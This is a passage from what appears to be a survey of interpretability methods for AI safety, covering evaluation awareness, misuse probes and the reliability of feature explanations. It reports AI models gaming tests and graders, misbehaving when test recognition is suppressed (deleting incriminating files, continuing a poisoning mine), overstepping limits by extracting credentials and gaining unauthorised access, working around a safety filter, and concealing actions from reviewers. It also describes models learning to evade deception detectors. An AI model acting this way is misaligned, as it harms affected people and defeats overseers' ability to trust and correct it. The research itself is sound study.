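| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | No figure given |

In one invented scenario, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing trade secrets to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that a maintenance window will let it delete files without leaving a record. The normal model refused to delete anything. With one of the testing directions suppressed, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files. The normal model didn't mention a test when it refused, so it may have behaved well partly because it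 recognised the test without saying so.

As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features scaled to the same length. These reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the result. But 8–9% was the highest result from 14 attempts, and most directions gave between 0% and 5%. The researchers also chose the steering strength by trial and error, and they could not rule out that some directions represent something about ethics as well as "this is fake". In the file-deletion case, the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, so the steering may have impaired its thinking more generally.

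Steering also puts the model in a state it may never enter on its own, so the researchers looked at 1,000 runs of the early version without steering. Among runs where the model had not mentioned a test, the four features predicted whether it would behave well only slightly better than chance. Recognizing tests seems to have had some influence on the model's behavior in ordinary runs, but to have explained little of the variation between them.

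In longer conversations, suppression mostly made the model more compliant. In one, the model ran a mine and had instructions to maximise production while putting responsible conduct first. Without suppression, the model called the situation a test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it continued production after learning that runoff was poisoning people in nearby villages. The researchers saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. They suspect that recognising a test may prompt the model to apply its principles.

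The score of zero misbehaviour in 100 scenarios partly reflects how the model acts when a scenario looks fake. If it took such a scenario for real, the rate might be several percentage points higher. The 8–9% is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because steering also affects other things in the model and real users rarely present such situations. The evidence for an improvement over Sonnet 4 is stronger, since Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved less when its recognition of tests was suppressed. The early version misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 when the researchers used some of the directions to suppress its recognition, so the progress during training came partly from spotting tests and partly from better behaviour.

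Anthropic released the model. It based the level of protection on tests for dangerous capabilities, which the internal findings did not affect. The company took the result mainly as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. It had already begun to filter out the least plausible ones, and without that filter, the model's scores for test awareness were about 25% higher.

### What the system cards of 2026 report

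By April 2026 Anthropic was also using these methods during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it picked concepts to watch for, including deception, distress, awareness of being tested and cheating on a task's scoring, and found matching SAE features. A program periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged some, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.7. A misleading feature label does limited harm here if someone reads the flagged transcript before drawing a conclusion.

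Much of what Anthropic has reported since then concerns tests and grading. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29% of Mythos Preview's audit transcripts. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

A model in training may also respond to being graded. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, gives figures from the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In coding exercises where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% involved an active attempt to exploit it. The model almost never stated this awareness. It affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging and remarks about its own openness, but not the code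 itself. If those figures are right, a reviewer who read only the code and the reasoning would have seen almost no sign of the awareness.

In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts its analyses of the models' internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. That placement fits their role, which is to help the company decide how far to trust its behavioural tests. They don't clear a model by themselves. The need for this check has grown because Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected.

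Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so internal findings about one should apply to the other. In Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts counted as showing test awareness, meaning they scored at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means weak evidence, or awareness unconnected to the model's behavior. cheema finds the wording confusing and the results incomplete, and considers the true prevalence unclear. The figure also depends on one model interpreting the readouts and another judging the interpretation, and both steps are imperfect. It can't be compared directly with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic changed its measurements in between.

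Anthropic had estimated how recognising a test affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by suppressing that recognition, and cheema finds such an estimate lacking for Mythos 5.2. Another outsider tried a cruder version that needs no access to activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the change in Fable 5.2 is large.

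Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It acted unethically more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking competition, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution. A developer therefore can't determine from an internal detector for "this is artificial" alone whether a test score is too good or too bad. The developer also needs to know how the model interprets the test's purpose.

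### Translating activations into text

An SAE feature gives an investigator a short label, which may be too crude to describe what a model is doing at a particular moment. Natural language autoencoders, which had helped agents to audit a deliberately misaligned model, produce sentences. The method works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on some text and save one activation, h.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h as part of its input and writes a description in English.
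3. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h, which is the same as making ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features. Text consists of separate tokens, so the researchers can't pass a gradient back through it as they would in an ordinary autoencoder. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser, which learns by trial and error which descriptions let the reconstructor succeed.

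Nobody needs to label any activations, and the descriptions can mention things that no researcher thought to look for. However, the reward depends on reconstruction, and a description can help the reconstructor even if some details are false. For example, an activation on a line of code might be described as "editing a settings file, nervous about being caught". If the first half carries nearly all the information that the reconstructor needs, training hardly penalises an invented second half. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can guess a plausible description from context. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to the methods used on Mythos Preview, notes that one of them may confabulate. Investigators therefore look for the same finding in SAE features or test it by steering.

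Anthropic made a broader claim in July 2026, when it described its work on J-space as evidence of a mental workspace in Claude. It says the workspace emerged without anyone designing it and holds thoughts absent from the model's output. Anthropic compares this to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In that theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and out of awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it.

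The residual stream looks like a candidate for such a workspace, since every layer reads from it and adds to it, but that alone does not make it a workspace in Baars's sense. Researchers also have to show that some small part of the stream holds the content in question, that several unrelated kinds of processing use that part, and that changing it alters all of them together. For example, if a model silently works out a city while answering a question and researchers replace that city in the workspace, the model's answers about the local language, currency and weather should all change. Such a workspace would be useful for safety because monitors could concentrate on a small part of the activations. It would not imply that the model is conscious, which is a separate question and disputed even in Baars's theory of the brain.

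### Investigating what a model did

The most detailed published investigations of this kind concern early versions of Mythos Preview, which sometimes took aggressive or destructive actions to finish a task. Anthropic used both SAE features and a verbaliser to study transcripts from training and from its own staff's coding sessions. How much this internal evidence added to the transcripts varied a good deal across four cases.

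In the first case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model had no signing credentials, so it searched the file system for some and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so, and the verbaliser's output described one step as "risky". Neither tool gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong. The internal evidence confirmed what a security engineer would have concluded from the commands.

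In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a version in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote this plan, though the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate, whereas an investigator who saw only the features might have concluded that it was scheming. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, and says they did not show that the model considered this wrong.

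The internal evidence mattered more when the model hid what it had done, because a reviewer might have accepted its plausible written explanation. The model had found a way to run code with permissions it was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. It wrote in a comment that this was to keep later comparisons of the files tidy. But the verbaliser described the same step as "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and manipulation were active.

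In the last case, a database contained the answer to the model's task, and the model had instructions not to read it. The model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that this was an accident. It then submitted the answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. The model had spelled out this idea in its reasoning, so investigators didn't need internal evidence for that part. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

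To look for causes, the researchers cut transcripts off just before a destructive action and had the model continue them many times while steering it in different directions. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a cautious and perfectionist character, made it stop and think more often. Positive-emotion directions were also more active leading up to destructive actions when the model wasn't steered.

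Another result suggests that correcting a model by editing one feature can be unreliable. Reducing the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model stop searching for credentials and pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately increasing it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. In some other settings, a small increase made the bad action more likely, while a larger one suppressed it. The feature seems to represent both the action and disapproval of it, so its effect depends on how strongly it is changed.

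More serious incidents followed. Anthropic has assessed four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and separately the test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 represents some of its reckless actions as transgressive, but this doesn't establish whether it treated its targets as real, because a model can represent an action as a break-in and still treat the target as part of an exercise. Investigators need a measure of whether the model treats its surroundings as real, such as the directions from the Sonnet 4.5 study, and they need to show that the measure is reliable in long hacking sessions.

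The incidents did lead Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its September card. It attributed the change to the uncertainty that the disclosures had created. The models' behavior was enough to justify the change, regardless of what their activations contained.

### Tracing a flaw to its training

Anthropic also investigated where Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviours came from. It compared the finished model with the version that had only been trained to predict text, using the same half-completed transcripts for both. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. The researchers had trouble connecting these changes to particular features, because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. Searching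 the training data for telltale phrases and commands, one of the simplest methods available, found the cause in some cases and worked better than examining the model's internals.

OpenAI had more success in 2025 with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow sets of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues deliberately produced it in GPT-4o, using examples such as insecure code and wrong advice on health and other subjects. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations, ran it on the model before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.

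A few of the features near the top were about characters. The most important, called the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable people in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad examples made them behave better. The bad examples had apparently strengthened a character that the model had already learned to imitate, which would explain why the harm spread far beyond code. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the harmful behavior.

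When only a small share of the training data was bad, the feature could become more active before the model's answers showed any sign of a problem. A developer could therefore track such a feature during training as an early warning, and look for the cause if its activity rises. The Mythos Preview results suggest caution about how often this will work. OpenAI also knew which data were bad and compared two versions of the model that differed in little else, whereas ordinary training changes many things at once.

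### Monitoring users

Companies also run probes on real traffic to catch people who seek help with weapons or cyberattacks. They use probes mostly because probes need little computation. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a separate monitoring model with eight billion weights needs about two million times as many. The probes that companies use are more elaborate, but they still need far less computation than a second language model that reads every conversation.

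Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. János Kramár, Joshua Engels and others described the work in January 2026, using cyberattacks as their test case. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design scores every token and averages the scores, which dilutes a short harmful passage. If 50 tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 for a prompt of 500 tokens and 0.01 for a prompt of 50,000, so no single threshold suits both. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but a long harmless document is then more likely to be flagged because one of its tokens scores high by mistake.

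The team developed probe designs that give more weight to the highest-scoring parts of a prompt, and these worked better on long prompts. To handle other unusual inputs, such as conversations with many turns and attempts to disguise a request, the probes also needed more varied training data. The most cost-effective approach was to score everything with the probe and use a language model to check only the cases where the probe's score was inconclusive.

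Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement. Its first classifiers against dangerous requests, from early 2025, were separate language models. They added about 24% to the cost of running Claude and raised the share of harmless requests that it refused by 0.38 percentage points. In the system Anthropic described a year later, probes on Claude's activations help to screen all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive classifier. The system cost about a fortieth as much as running a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused about one request in 2,000. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to a wide range of forbidden questions.

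Those figures are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how well the probes would do alone. A low refusal rate also depends partly on the threshold a company chooses. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless work, because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Even so, monitoring is the clearest case of internal methods becoming part of a product.

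### Outside checks

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because it requires the model's weights. The AI Security Institute and Apollo independently confirmed that the model's outputs mention being tested, but neither checked the claim that the model behaves better because it internally recognises tests.

The nearest thing to a replication is a project in the MATS training programme, described in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, which used open models deliberately trained to act differently under evaluation. In one experiment, Hua and his colleagues taught a model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code only when it took the situation for a test. Steering it with a direction taken from the model before this training made it write code as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers knew how the model behaved outside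 tests and could check the steered model against that, which Anthropic could not do. But a trained habit with one clear cue is much simpler than whatever Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognise a test.

OpenAI's account of broad misalignment has stronger support. In 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on narrow sets of bad advice. They found a single direction in the activations that mediated the resulting harmful behaviour. Removing a direction taken from one of these models also reduced misbehaviour in models trained on different data. The group didn't use OpenAI's model or a sparse autoencoder, so the finding that one shared representation drives the effect probably doesn't depend on OpenAI's tools.

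## How far can an explanation of a model be trusted?

When investigators read "cleanup to avoid detection" from an activation, or see a feature for fake material become more active, they rely on an explanation of what that activation or feature represents. A wrong explanation is hard to spot because it usually makes sense too.

Researchers might claim, for example, that a certain circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The claim is faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the circuit. It is complete if the circuit accounts for nearly all refusals. It is specific if it explains the refusals better than a claim about a random set of components of the same size, and better than a simpler explanation such as "the model refuses whenever the prompt contains the word 'bomb'". It is stable if researchers find the same circuit when they use different prompts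 or rerun their tools from a different random start.

Barez and colleagues sort such tests into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of performance that remains when reconstructed activations replace the real ones |
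| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Overlap between results from different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without the parts, and performance kept with only those parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

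A false explanation will be stable if a tool makes the same mistake every time, and it may be easier to understand than the true one if it is simpler. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers check whether explanations are understandable more often than whether they match the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations. A false explanation is less likely to pass tests of faithfulness, completeness and causal validity by accident, because those tests involve changing or replacing parts of the model.

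The survey's specificity score is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a circuit lowers refusal by 6 points and each of two controls by 2 points, the score is 6/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.6. With seven such controls it would be 0.3, so two scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same controls. The score does not measure whether an explanation beats a simpler one, and the survey's protocol makes the comparison with random components in a separate step.

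Few explanations pass every test. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. They also concede that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources in a large study.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers. If a model had one true list of features and the autoencoder found it, the starting numbers would not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these numbers and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two autoencoders had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features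 for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each.

Training more dictionaries helped, but slowly. With nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched features had good descriptions, so each dictionary had missed things that another found. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception.

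Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to study the features that fail to reappear. Most features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with an average of about 75%. This does not contradict the 30% for Llama, because GPT-2 is small, the dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and the matching rule was looser. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

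Taken together, though, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Different runs can produce different axes for the same region, just as a town on a flat map can be located by north–south and east–west lines or by two diagonals. In that case, the region is a real property of the model, but the individual features depend partly on the choice of axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling features from several runs, removing duplicates and building a new dictionary from the features that recur most often. On GPT-2, the new dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones, explained almost as much of the activations and stayed competitive on SAEBench. But this method drops rare features, and a feature for a hidden behaviour may well be rare. For a single important claim, it is simpler to check a second dictionary trained from a different random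 seed. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed. Some of the agreement between them may come from that, which limits their use for this check.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate because a narrower one activates in its place, follows from how autoencoders are trained. Suppose the activation on "snake" contains one unit of a direction for words that begin with S and one unit of a perpendicular direction for snakes. Two separate features reproduce it with a total activity of 2. A single snake feature that points halfway between the two directions reproduces it just as well with an activity of about 1.41, and the S feature can stay at zero. Training penalises total activity, so it favours the second solution. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this holds as long as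 the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

The result is a detector with arbitrary gaps. *SAEBench* (2025) describes an S feature that is active on 95% of the words it should cover and inactive on the other 5% for no visible reason. Researchers can find the gaps by training a probe for the same property and looking for words where the probe is active and the feature is not, but this takes labelled examples, which the autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, so that a narrow feature further down cannot take over cases that a broad feature should cover. Their reconstructions are somewhat less accurate.

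Every dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ordinary dictionaries explained about 85% of the variance in the activations. The other 15% may be noise or something the model uses, and errors add up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced every MLP with its cross-layer transcoder reconstruction. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

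Attribution graphs get around this by adding an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. With the error terms and the frozen attention, the graph reproduces the model's activations on that prompt exactly. But the error terms have no labels, so if much of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph has not explained the answer.

A small reconstruction error does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%. The test was hard because the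 artificial space had only 100 dimensions, where random directions overlap nearly five times as much as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The percentages may therefore be too pessimistic for a real model.

### Plausible features from random networks

A method that finds meaning in a trained model should find much less in an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate it. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

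The likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still turns the word "court" into much the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a "court" feature that is easy to describe. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers instead, scores fell almost to the level of guessing. However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words than those in random networks, which stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as comparing them with those from a random network.

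Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on real models, using dictionaries with some of the numbers fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
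| Changing a targeted fact in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One version of the partly random dictionaries let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a substantial learned component. The experiment therefore shows that these four scores can't establish what autoencoders have learned, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing. Random baselines are a limited remedy because they can reveal that a score means little but can't identify which features are real.

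### How well descriptions predict activations

Most people who use a dictionary of features see only the descriptions. Researchers usually test a description by giving it to a language model along with a set of texts and asking which texts activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose did this for dictionaries of about 32,000 features, using 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Descriptions that score at this level are useful for deciding where to look, but they are poor evidence by themselves.

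A low score can mean either that the description is bad or that the feature has no simple meaning. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that it is hard to tell which from this kind of test.

A more demanding test is to write new texts from the description and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) shows two descriptions that failed completely: "web development instructions" for a feature that responds to the programming language Dart, and "third-person singular verbs" for one that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A language model trained for the purpose found the right answer in both cases. These are chosen examples, so they show that plausible descriptions can be wrong, but not how often. *SAGE* (2025) has an AI agent propose several descriptions, test each and revise them, whereas the usual method writes one description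 in a single pass without testing it. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, thinks the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may likewise "tell a plausible but incomplete story".

Natural language autoencoders can also get details wrong, because their training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not every detail is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares this to the problem with a model's written reasoning. In both cases, people treat text that a model has learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the method's inventors found that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these claims rarer. Such claims are at least easy to check against the text,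 unlike claims about the model's motives.

### Patches that take another route

Researchers usually address such doubts with interventions, because a patch that changes the output has a real effect. But that effect may come from a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) was the first paper to describe how this happens.

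Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts about France and −1 on prompts about Italy, but no later layer uses it. The second can change the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from the French prompt to the Italian one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. Copying only the part that lies along the diagonal between the two numbers gives (0, 1) instead. This changes the second number, so the model answers "Paris". A researcher who tried only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the model uses it to represent the country.

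Such misleading directions are easy to find by accident, because some methods search for whichever direction changes the output most. The best known of these methods is distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by trial and error which direction to patch. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in an MLP layer that earlier research had shown to matter little for the task. They also used DAS successfully in the residual stream, where they think the illusion is less common, and confirmed the result using what was already known about the circuit. Other researchers have disputed their view that the pathway is dormant.

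In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how widespread the problem is. They compared the directions learned by DAS with a patch that copies the whole state at a given place, which involves no learning and can pass on only what the network computed there. In one example, they measured how much a small Qwen model's answer changed when a film review was switched from positive to negative. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of that change, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. Across six small models, copying the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

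Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. A large excess over the whole's effect is therefore no sign that the direction has isolated the concept more cleanly. Much of the excess arose because later positions attended more to the patched state than they would have to the real one. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess.

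The main cause was the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a bigger change in the answer. At the last state before the output, copying everything must reproduce the full change exactly, but DAS trained with this objective typically overshot, with a median between 1.6 and 3 times the full change depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, so that it targeted the correct amount, the result was within about 3% of that amount in the median case. The new objective also removed most of the excess inside the network.

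A proposed route test checks directions that have already been learned. It compares the learned patch with the whole-state patch, both alone and in combination with one other part of the sentence. The test found 4,300 places where the learned direction changed the answer but the whole state had no significant effect in that direction. It requires no further training, but it can't settle whether a larger effect from the learned patch matters, because that depends on how the result will be used. An engineer who wants to control the model may find a strong effect useful whatever route it takes, but a researcher who wants to know where the model carries the sentiment of a review should not rely on the results from those 4,300 places.

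### Probes that respond to something else

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be the property its builder intended. Tests and ordinary requests also differ in layout, since many tests are multiple-choice questions. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat, and it seemed nearly perfect. But when she had another model rewrite ordinary requests in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every conversational prompt taken from a test.

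Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout cut the false positives to 7.2%. That remedy seems to have worked, but the new probe was tested on fresh prompts from the same four collections it had trained on, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. Testing it on prompts from a fifth collection would be a better check.

Even with a sound probe, comparing models is difficult. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then built a probe direction from each of the 36 pairs while keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores for test awareness rose steeply with model size when one pair was used (a correlation of +0.94) and fell when another was used (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. That share could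 be low because four models from one family may not differ much on any measure, but the reversals are still a problem for anyone who has used a single wording.

Noël's remedy is to average over many wordings. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly reliable comparison, the usual design with one wording scores 0.018. Unlimited test questions would raise the score only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, which is much better but still mediocre.

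Probes for harm and deception have similar faults. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that detectors of malicious prompts wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes also respond to honest answers. They also found that the wording of the instructions used to build a probe explained 70.6% of the variance in its performance. Their best general probe raised the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

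*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that a probe limited to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations transferred to new kinds of deception almost as well as a probe trained directly on them. However, the researchers needed labelled examples of the new deception to choose the components. Good probes for unfamiliar deception therefore seem to exist, but nobody has shown how to choose them in advance, as a developer would have to.

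A probe can also detect a feature well without pointing in that feature's direction. Heimersheim, writing on a forum as StefanHex, explains that the best classifier for truth generally doesn't point in the truth direction. If that direction overlaps with another feature, the best classifier points in a different direction so that the other feature doesn't affect its output. The difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements is a better direction for steering.

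### What shared benchmarks show

On the benchmark *MIB* (2025), methods that estimate the importance of each connection or learn which connections to keep found the best circuits. DAS did best at finding where a model holds an intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. SAE features did no better than neurons at this task.

Entries to a public contest later improved on these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the circuit-finding entries gained most from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. This suggests that checking for stability also makes a circuit more faithful. The entries on intermediate values gained from more flexible, non-linear methods.

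The second result needs more caution because the benchmark intervenes on the proposed location and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, and a patch can cause that change through a mechanism the model does not normally use. On CausalGym, an older benchmark that scores the size of the change, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that DAS leads because of this excess effect, not because it found a better location. More flexible methods have more ways to produce an excess, so a high score may identify the best tool for controlling a model rather than the best explanation of how it works.

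Results on SAEBench are a reason for similar caution about dictionaries. Barez and colleagues note that better reconstruction at the same sparsity, which most new designs are meant to achieve, does not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

### Training a model against a detector

The discussion so far covers models that stay fixed while researchers look for an explanation. A developer could also use an internal detector during training, for example by lowering the reward whenever a deception probe responds. The known risk is that the model learns to hide its deception from the probe instead of learning to stop deceiving. Experiments on open models have produced both outcomes, and the probe stops responding in either case.

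This happens for the same reason as with DAS. Optimisation finds whatever scores well on the objective, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Heimersheim gives a small example from work he supervised. His group has a measure of how strongly a model favours a given direction, and known features score higher on it than random directions. When the researchers searched for the directions with the highest scores, they found pathological ones.

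There is still a serious case for using internal signals. Training on outputs can't correct deliberate underperformance that looks like inability. It can also go wrong in the same way, since a model may learn to satisfy the grader, so avoiding internal signals doesn't remove the problem. A milder use of these signals is to screen data before training begins, as with persona vectors. This puts much less pressure on the detector than penalising the model at every step.

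The objection to training a model against a detector is that a failure would be hard to see. The developer starts with a flawed model and a detector that reveals the flaw, and may end up with a model that has the same flaw and a detector that no longer reveals it. That is worse than not training. Keeping some detectors out of training helps only if they measure something different from the ones used. Two deception probes built from similar examples may depend on nearly the same direction, and a model that has learned to evade one will probably evade the other.

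Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point, and by testing the behaviour itself in situations not used in training. It is uncertain how well these precautions would work for a frontier model trained for a long time. A developer with only one good detector for a dangerous behaviour should probably keep it for testing.

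## Should researchers seek full understanding or useful tools?

Nobody can fully explain how a large language model works, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether a full explanation should remain the goal. Supporters of ambitious interpretability want an account of a model's computation that leaves little out and that other people can check. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability pick a concrete safety problem and use any technique based on the model's internals that measurably helps, even if most of the model stays unexplained. Google DeepMind's team announced a move to the pragmatic approach in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar move a year later. Between the two announcements, a researcher at Goodfire argued that full understanding is much nearer than most of the field believes.

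### Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic work

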